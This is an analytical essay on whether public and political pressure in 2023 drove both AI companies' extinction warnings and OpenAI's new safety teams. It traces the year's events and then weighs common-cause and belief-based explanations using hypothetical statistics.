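# Did outside pressure in 2023 produce both AI companies' extinction warnings and their new safety teams?

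## What happened between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023

In 2023 the leaders of several artificial intelligence companies warned publicly that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. That year their companies also made safety promises to the White House, and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, set up two new teams to prevent catastrophes. All of this happened within a year of ChatGPT's release, which had made AI a subject of daily news and then of congressional hearings.

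The companies' leaders may have funded safety work because they feared what they were building. Or outside pressure, meaning public attention, press scrutiny and the prospect of regulation, may have pushed the companies into both issuing the warnings and creating the teams. If pressure alone explains both, the leaders' beliefs need not have caused any of the spending.

### The companies and their safety teams

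OpenAI is a San Francisco company founded in 2015. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled it and legal caps limited what investors could earn, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 announced a further investment of several billion dollars. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is Google's main AI laboratory. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Unlike the others, Meta, the owner of Facebook, let anyone download and modify some of its most advanced models.

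A safety team works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. This is separate from keeping abuse and pornography out of a chatbot or making its answers more accurate, which companies also employ people to do. By Altman's account, OpenAI did both kinds of work while preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It reduced the amount of erotic text in the model's training data, which is content moderation. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, to test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. That is safety work, because a model that can act and copy itself without help might escape its developers' control. Other safety staff do alignment research, looking for ways to train models to do what people intend.

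A safety team's allocation is the people, money and computing power the company actually gives it, which can differ a good deal from what the company announces.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause for six months |
| 1 May | The press reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
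| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets four chief executives at the White House |
| 16 May | Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 5 July | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team |
| 21 July | Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments |
| 26 July | Four companies launch the Frontier Model Forum |
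| 12 September | Eight more companies join the voluntary commitments |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team |
| October | President Joe Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| 1 and 2 November | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit |

### From the pause letter to the Senate

The first organised demand on the companies came a few months after ChatGPT's release, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The letter also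 asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm.

More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the letter in March, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. According to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected a voluntary pause. Altman objected at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But Business Insider quoted him as agreeing with "parts of the thrust", and he pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training it and releasing it.

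In early May the press reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had quit his job at Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. A few days later Harris and senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). The officials wanted the companies to tell policymakers and the public more about their systems, find ways to check that the systems were safe, and protect them from attackers. Biden dropped in and told the chief executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger" (Associated Press, *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*, 2023). Nobody from Meta was on the list of participants.

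On 16 May Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI. He added that the industry did not have to wait for Congress and that he hoped it would act voluntarily.

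Altman went further than the senators had asked. He proposed:

- a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale and could take the license away;
- a set of safety standards, with tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can replicate itself and escape;
- audits by independent experts.

Asked where the line for a license should fall, Altman said the amount of computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a test of capabilities, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on small companies. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified beside him, warned that the rules could instead become so heavy that only the big companies could comply. It is therefore hard to read Altman's request as a pure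 sacrifice, or as something the senators extracted, since he volunteered most of the detail. When he testified again two years later, he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Of the year's risk statements (public declarations by a company or its leaders that AI could cause catastrophe), this one involved the most senior people.

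Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and the heads of two smaller companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI. Bill Gates and Congressman Ted Lieu signed too. The statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of publication, 38 of them from Google DeepMind according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Musk did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun,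 who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Altman had criticised the pause letter in April, but he signed this statement, mostly because it required nothing of him. His complaint had been about the pause, and the new statement proposed neither a pause nor any other measure. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, left policy out on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite people who agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, was more critical, arguing that the lack of detail let the companies talk up the power of their technology without limiting their own options. He also reported the linguist Emily Bender's complaint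 that attention should go to the harm companies were already doing.

Both readings fit the text. A signature that commits the signer to nothing is weak evidence of what the signer believes, though signing may still have hurt the signer's reputation. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. He said it went to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the laboratories, where some employees then signed. If he is right, these leaders were already worried before the publicity, and in 2023 they became willing to say so publicly. But he organised the campaign, so he had good reason to describe it that way.

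### Superalignment

Five weeks later OpenAI announced a team to work on the danger named in the statement. The team would focus on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that nobody knew how to control it.

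The technical problem was supervision. OpenAI trained its models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they would often be unable to do if the system were far more capable than they were.

OpenAI's plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, and then to use large amounts of computing power to run that research at scale. Getting to the first such system would take three steps:

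1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the work, and study how far what it learns carries over to tasks that people cannot supervise at all.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

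OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 when he spoke to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview. For this the company promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", compute being the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. The wording matters. It covers a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and not a fifth of everything it would buy later. So even a promise kept in full would have meant a shrinking share of a growing company's resources. (Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20%.)

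OpenAI already had an alignment team, and most of its members moved to Superalignment, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The July announcement combined work OpenAI was already doing with several new elements: the compute promise, the deadline, a co-founder as co-leader and a call for recruits. Anyone who calls Superalignment a response to the events of spring 2023 needs to specify which of these parts they mean.

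### The White House commitments

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The full text is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to self-replication. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They would also give priority to research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate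 change.

The commitments had two large limits. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover GPT-4. There was also no enforcement. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien added in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to test for dangers, but not to base release decisions on the results.

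The companies made these commitments under the threat of legislation, and meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing legislation, and the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, 2024).

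Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in May, but in July the company made the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could evidently make the commitments without endorsing the warning.

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies making the most advanced models. Its aims included independent, standardised evaluation of these models' capabilities and agreement on good practice for developing and releasing them. Amazon, Inflection and Meta had made the same White House commitments but were not founding members.

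### Preparedness and the autumn summit

OpenAI's second new team, Preparedness, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, was to measure how dangerous the company's next models were and to prepare protections against them. Its focus was nearer than that of Superalignment, which was to find methods for controlling machines that did not yet exist. OpenAI asked Preparedness to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model copying itself and adjusting to new surroundings without human help. The team also had to write a policy on how OpenAI would evaluate its most capable models, what protective actions it could take, and who would oversee the process. To find dangers it had not thought of, and to recruit, OpenAI ran a public contest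 with $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten winning entries.

OpenAI made the link to governments explicit in its announcement of the team. It opened with its July commitments and said that they centrally included the risks on the agenda of the UK's AI Safety Summit, then six days away. This is good evidence about why the announcement came when it did, but weaker evidence about why the team existed, since a company can time the publicity for something it had decided on earlier.

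Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House had been preparing since the summer, also came in October. The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The administration later announced Apple's signature together with a progress report on the order, according to The Washington Times (2024).

### What the dates leave open

The warnings, promises and safety teams all came within a few months of one another, while attention and political interest were rising. This is the timing one would expect if outside pressure caused all three. OpenAI announced Superalignment two months after the White House meeting and seven weeks after the Senate hearing, and it announced Preparedness just before an international summit.

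But the same dates are consistent with people like Sutskever acting on their beliefs. He signed the extinction statement in May and took charge of Superalignment in July. Technology and money could also explain the timing. GPT-4 gave researchers a more capable system to worry about, and Microsoft's billions helped pay for the chips and staff to address those worries. More than one of these explanations could be true. Pressure might account for the signatures and conviction for the teams, or the other way round.

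## How a common cause differs from a belief that drives spending

When two things happen together more often than they would by chance, one may cause the other, or both may have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) recounts the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They fall ill together because they eat at the same restaurants, where the food is sometimes bad, and not because one infects the other.

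Outside pressure may have caused both the risk statements and the safety teams of 2023. But a leader's belief could also have caused both, since someone who fears AI might sign a warning and pay for a safety team. In either case, the signature would not have caused the team. The important questions are which common cause was at work and whether the teams' funding depended on what anyone believed.

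### Five possible routes

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as something that makes a difference "from what would have happened without it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). The table applies this idea to five ways pressure, belief, statements and teams could be connected. An arrow means "causes".

| Route | If there had been no pressure | Did belief affect the spending? |
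|---|---|---|
| Belief → statement; belief → team | The company would have done both anyway | Yes |
| Pressure → statement; pressure → team | The company would have done neither | No |
| Pressure → belief → statement and team | The company would have done neither | Yes |
| Statement → team | It depends on whether the company would still have made the statement | Only if belief led to the statement |
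| Belief → team; pressure → date of the team | The team would have existed, but from a different date | Yes |

Sociologists who study organisations have a theory of how outside pressure could directly produce both the warnings and the safety teams. Organisations under such pressure create formal structures to look legitimate, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which applies the theory to ethics staff at technology companies. Their daily work may not change, in which case the new structure is an example of ceremonial adoption. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) adds that public commitments and official structures both signal to outsiders that a company has adapted. If so, a company under pressure has reason to want a statement and a team at the same time.

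A team created because of pressure can still do real work. A company that expects a licensing law might want capable people to run the tests the law will require. *Minimum Viable Ethics* also notes that employees can sometimes turn a symbolic change into a substantive one.

Outside pressure can lead a company to fund a safety team either directly or by changing what its executives believe. Suppose a chief executive spends a spring answering questions about extinction, comes to take the danger more seriously, and then funds a team. The belief caused the spending, because an executive who heard the same questions and remained unconvinced would not have funded the team. But without the pressure there would have been no team, just as if the executive had created it to please senators. So proof that the teams would not have existed without outside pressure would not show that belief was irrelevant.

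A public statement can also oblige a company to act, whatever its reasons for making it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts companies' public promises to test their models as "tying hands", because a company that breaks them faces consequences. Some of these may be legal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. This could apply to the voluntary commitments, but hardly to the extinction statement, which promised nothing. Still, a signatory who then did nothing about safety might have looked hypocritical.

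Finally, pressure may affect only when a company creates a team it already intended to create. No sharp line separates this route from the others. It is natural to say that the company would have had the team anyway if pressure brought it forward by three months, but much less so if pressure brought it forward by five years, during which the technology changed completely.

### An example in which belief plays no part

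In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are under outside pressure. A company under pressure has a 0.8 chance of issuing a risk statement and a 0.7 chance of creating a safety team. A company without pressure has a 0.1 chance of each. Within each half, whether a company issues a statement is independent of whether it creates a team, and nobody's beliefs affect either one.

| | Companies with a statement | Of these, with a team | Companies without a statement | Of these, with a team |
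|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Not under pressure | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| All | 450 | 285 (63%) | 550 | 115 (21%) |

The chance of a team given a statement is (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.285 ÷ 0.45, or about 63%.

In the bottom row, companies that warn about AI are three times as likely to have a safety team, but only because most of them were under pressure and most of the others were not. The gap therefore doesn't show that they mean what they say. With or without a warning, 70% of the companies under pressure have a safety team, as do 10% of those not under pressure. Reichenbach described this by saying that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

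The same table would describe belief equally well with its rows relabeled "leader is worried" and "leader is not worried" and every number unchanged. The correlation between statements and teams is therefore not evidence for pressure over belief, or for belief over pressure.

Holding pressure fixed is also harder in practice than in the example, because real pressure comes in degrees. Suppose half of the companies under pressure face intense pressure, with a 0.95 chance of making a statement and a 0.9 chance of having a team, and the other half face mild pressure, with chances of 0.65 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.7, but across both groups about 74% of companies with a statement have a team, compared with 55% of those without. A researcher who recorded pressure only as present or absent could mistake this gap for the effect of belief.

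A pattern across many cases does not settle what happened in one of them. The numbers in the encyclopedia's entry on Reichenbach for the theatre troupe imply that bad food is to blame on about 88% of the nights when both actors are ill. On the other nights, they fell ill for separate reasons. There were only a handful of leading AI companies in 2023, and each provides only one case.

### Why a shock to everyone cannot explain differences

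A common cause can be real and still explain only a little of the link between two things, as an old argument about smoking shows. When studies in the 1950s linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that an unknown gene might cause both smoking and the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference in cancer, which they thought implausible. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, add that researchers have since found gene variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher proposed, but their effect is far too weak to explain the link.

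By Cornfield's reasoning, the size of the gap that a common cause can explain depends on how unevenly the cause is spread. In the example above, 89% of the companies with a statement were under pressure, against 18% of the others. That ratio of almost five is enough to make teams three times as common among companies with statements. If every company had been under the same pressure, the ratio would have been one, and pressure could not have explained any gap.

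The main limit on outside pressure as an explanation for 2023 is that ChatGPT's success and Washington's interest reached all the leading companies within a few months. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause, comparing individuals will not reveal it and will only pick out those who are more susceptible. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would not explain which of them got lung cancer, and its effect would show only in a comparison with a population that smoked less.

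The same AI companies before ChatGPT are the equivalent of the population that smoked less. Comparing 2022 with 2023 can show the effect of a shock that affected them all, while comparing OpenAI with Meta in 2023 can only show why they reacted differently to it. The weakness of comparing the two years is that many other things changed, including the models and the money.

Dobbin and Sutton faced a similar difficulty in *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), a study of 279 American employers between 1955 and 1985. Many employers set up special offices after new laws on discrimination, workplace safety and benefits, although the laws did not require them to. To check whether employers were creating more offices of every kind, the researchers also counted labour relations offices, which no major new law affected, and found no general rise. The equivalent check for 2023 would be whether safety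 teams grew faster than research teams that politicians weren't asking about.

Pressure can still help explain differences between companies if some were more exposed or more sensitive to it. Dobbin and Sutton found that the new offices appeared first in organisations vulnerable to government scrutiny. OpenAI was plainly more exposed than most in 2023, since it had made ChatGPT and its chief executive testified to the Senate. Sensitivity is harder to establish. It has to be measured by something other than whether a company created a safety team, such as how much business the company stood to lose from a licensing law. Otherwise one can always say that the companies that created teams were the sensitive ones, and no evidence could count against the explanation.

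Belief in the risk of extinction might have made a company sensitive to outside pressure. Perhaps a worried chief executive needed that pressure to move money away from products, and an unworried one would have ignored it. The safety team would then have required both belief and pressure, and it would make no sense to ask which of them produced it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that made the same commitments on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The scores varied widely, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and an average of 53%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a pledge they all made cannot explain why their scores differ.

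### How much a signature reveals about belief

A signature is good evidence of belief only if people without the belief would be unlikely to sign. Suppose a chief executive is as likely as not to fear extinction from AI, and 90% of executives who fear it would sign a warning. If only 10% of the others would sign, a signature raises the probability that the executive fears extinction from 50% to 90%. But if pressure would lead 80% of the others to sign, a signature raises it only to 53%. Under that much pressure, a refusal would be stronger evidence than a signature, because it would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

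People sometimes sign statements they only partly believe. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard from 37 early signatories of the March pause letter. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

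The interview sample was small, and few of the people in it had a company to protect. The pause letter also made many claims, so a signer could disagree with some of them, but it would be odd to sign the one-sentence extinction statement while rejecting most of it. The interviews show that people can sign a statement without believing it, but they don't show that Altman, Hassabis or Amodei did so.

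Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) examines how states convince one another that they are serious. Its central idea is that a signal works when it requires a sacrifice that would deter anyone who was bluffing. Some sacrifices are made later, in instalments, and the sender may stop making them. OpenAI's four-year promise of computing power for Superalignment was of this kind. Announcing it was easy, but keeping it would have meant giving up chips that OpenAI could have used for products, so the team's actual allocation is better evidence of the company's priorities than the announcement.

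### Three tests

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a company had already approved and funded a safety team before ChatGPT's release, the pressure that followed could at most have changed the team's size or the date of its announcement. Similarly, if leaders were expressing the same fears years earlier, pressure did not create those fears. It might still have led them to spend money on safety, since people can worry about something for years without paying to fix it. But companies can also act on pressure they expect. An AI company about to release a striking product might hire safety staff because it can guess what regulators will ask.

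Another test is to compare companies that faced similar pressure. If they created similar teams whatever their leaders believed, pressure is the better explanation. If the companies with the most worried leaders spent more on safety, that suggests belief drove the spending, provided those companies were not also the richest or the most exposed to pressure. With so few companies, one unusual case could change the result.

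Once outside pressure eases, a company that created a safety team only to satisfy outsiders has little reason to keep paying for it, whereas a leader who fears extinction has as much reason as before. But a team's survival wouldn't prove that its company's leaders fear extinction. The employers Dobbin and Sutton studied went on creating the offices at least as fast after the Reagan administration began cutting back enforcement of the employment laws in 1981. By then managers had stopped describing the offices as a way to comply with the law and had begun to defend them as good for business. A safety team could also last because it is good for business, for example if customers want reliable models. And a team might close even though its company's leaders were sincere, if they moved its work elsewhere or decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

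## The case that outside pressure produced both

On this view, AI executives responded in 2023 as managers in other industries have when politicians and reporters began asking whether their products were safe. They admitted the danger, promised to behave responsibly and created offices they could cite as evidence. Governments told the companies what they wanted and by when, and OpenAI presented its new teams as part of its response.

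Critics such as the technology columnist Brian Merchant and Meta's Yann LeCun have argued that outside pressure produced the warnings, but they said little about the new safety teams. The argument that it also produced the teams comes from economists and sociologists who study why organisations under scrutiny create new structures. The case is strongest when the two arguments are combined, because a single cause then explains both the warnings and the teams.

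### How much pressure there was

By the end of March 2023, public alarm had reached Congress. Senator Chris Murphy wrote, incorrectly, that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." That was seven weeks before Altman's Senate hearing.

The White House then kept up the contact it had begun with the chief executives in May. Its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions a follow-up cybersecurity meeting that the companies had asked for, a June trip by Biden to consult experts in San Francisco, and a July meeting between Harris and consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. By the time the seven companies made their commitments, the administration had discussed the text with 20 other governments. It was also drafting an executive order and promising to pursue bipartisan legislation, so any company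 that signed had good reason to expect binding rules.

British pressure came later but had a deadline, the AI Safety Summit. According to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers opened formal talks with the leading companies in early September, less than two months before the summit. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

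The public largely approved of such plans. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reported a survey of nine countries, and most people in each wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. Support ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the United Kingdom and Singapore. In seven of the nine, people most often chose an AI safety institute to have overall responsibility for AI safety. But the government released these figures in late October to support its own policy, months after the extinction statement and the Superalignment announcement. The figures suggest that voters would have welcomed regulation, but they don't show that concern had risen since ChatGPT's release.

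### Were the warnings marketing or lobbying?

Merchant made the marketing charge two months before the extinction statement, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that a chief executive would keep telling the public how worried he was about his own product because fear helped to sell it. Merchant said that people want to try something that might transform the world, and that large companies, which he expected to provide most of OpenAI's income, buy automation partly because they fear their competitors will. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that this fear had driven much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Merchant also thought OpenAI's conduct showed that it was not truly frightened of its model, since a frightened company would not have put it in a search engine open to billions of people. Altman's defence was that early release let OpenAI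 make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low".

Other journalists said much the same of the extinction statement. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called it very convenient for the people making it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link between the statement and the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation before, and had won a say in writing the laws.

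Marketing and lobbying are different motives for the warnings, and only lobbying supports the case for outside pressure. A company that frightens people to win customers would do so even if lawmakers ignored it, but it has reason to lobby only when a law seems likely.

Days before the British summit, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying", and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He feared rules that would eliminate freely downloadable models. His employer released such models, so he was not a neutral observer, but the worry has persisted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups do not.

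Talk of extinction may also have drawn attention away from rules the companies disliked. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists this among its benefits to technology companies, which can appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules for the less powerful systems they already sell. Kayser-Bril (2026) develops the argument furthest, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He writes that in early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which the industry saw as a threat to profits. He argues that warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones who could help. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement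 in a speech and, seconds later, praised the American voluntary commitments. Some months afterwards, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that the companies issued them for that reason. He himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. His main example of insincerity is the March pause letter, whose signatories kept building models. But the leaders of OpenAI and Google had rejected that letter.

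Hassabis denied LeCun's accusation in an interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He said he worried about present harms such as misinformation and bias, about misuse, and about whether people could control more advanced systems later. He wanted to discuss regulation early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His list answers the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other risks, but it doesn't establish his motive, since a lobbyist could have given the same answer.

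Amodei has since faced the opposite complaint, that warnings like his have turned the public against AI. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he agreed that the public dislikes AI but blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. If the warnings were advertising, they do not seem to have won over the public. They may still have persuaded the corporate managers Merchant had in mind, and the charge that they were advertising remains popular. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and notes that executives have moved from warning about extinction to warning about lost jobs.

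The lobbying theory has two weaknesses. First, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that executives in profitable industries try to influence regulation whatever the subject, and that a wider range of dangers gives legislators more reason to regulate. Second, in Kayser-Bril's own history, cigarette companies responded to threats of regulation by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe. If the prospect of regulation were enough to make executives announce that their product might kill everyone, those industries should have done so too. The theory therefore needs an explanation specific to AI, either that the danger makes the product look impressive, as Merchant thought, or that the executives believed the danger was real.

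Some of the outside pressure the companies faced in the autumn was also a reaction to what they had said in the spring. Altman gave senators a detailed licensing proposal in his testimony, and von der Leyen borrowed her language from a statement that the companies' leaders had signed.

### What governments asked for and what OpenAI reported

The best evidence that outside pressure produced the safety teams is in OpenAI's own documents. In the text OpenAI published, the seventh White House commitment is headed "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". Under it the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", protecting privacy and children, and managing AI's risks. The wording is loose, with no budget, staff numbers or date, and at most technology companies "trust and safety" means the people who deal with abuse and harmful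 content. But the government asked for research and stronger teams, and OpenAI agreed to provide both.

In September Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas they had to cover. One was "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". Another was responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance which dangers it will monitor and when it would slow down or stop. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies on 27 October, and the government's list also includes Inflection.

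When a government asked about its research priorities, OpenAI (2023) presented its two safety teams as its investment in them. It dated its answer 26 October, the day it announced Preparedness. Under a heading on priority research and investment, it wrote that it was meeting the need for scientific breakthroughs and better preparation "by creating two new teams: Superalignment and Preparedness". It repeated the promise of a fifth of its computing power and the four-year deadline.

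Preparedness matches what governments wanted especially closely. The first White House commitment covers testing for three of the team's four subjects, all except persuasion. In December the team's leader told senators about its work. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) called OpenAI's safety efforts "one more way in which we are meeting our voluntary commitments".

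A week before the summit, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) describes the fund as an important part of fulfilling the companies' promise to help outsiders find flaws. The sum was small for companies of that size, and philanthropists supplied part of it, but the fund is the plainest case in 2023 of AI companies saying they were spending money on safety because they had told a government they would.

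### Describing existing work in a government's terms

A company that had planned a safety team for its own reasons would have written much the same documents. OpenAI had to write something under each of the nine headings Britain supplied. Some of what it included was older than Britain's request.

| What Britain asked about | What OpenAI reported | What existed before the request |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling | A Preparedness Framework in development; a board run with Microsoft that approves releases | The board, which had reviewed GPT-4 |
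| Evaluations and red-teaming | Tests of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 | The GPT-4 tests |
| Model reporting | System cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks | The cards for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 |
| Research on risks | Superalignment and Preparedness | Superalignment |

Britain's request evidently did not cause OpenAI to test GPT-4, which the company had released six months earlier. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team about two months before the request and 16 days before the White House commitments, so neither text can have caused that announcement, unless OpenAI already knew in early July what it would be signing. The documents OpenAI wrote for governments do little to show when it conceived each team.

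Officials may well have taken the dangers listed in the first White House commitment from what the companies were already doing, which could explain why the commitment resembles Preparedness. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside experts test it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, for risks from tool use, and for self-replication. The White House list, written months later, names nearly the same dangers.

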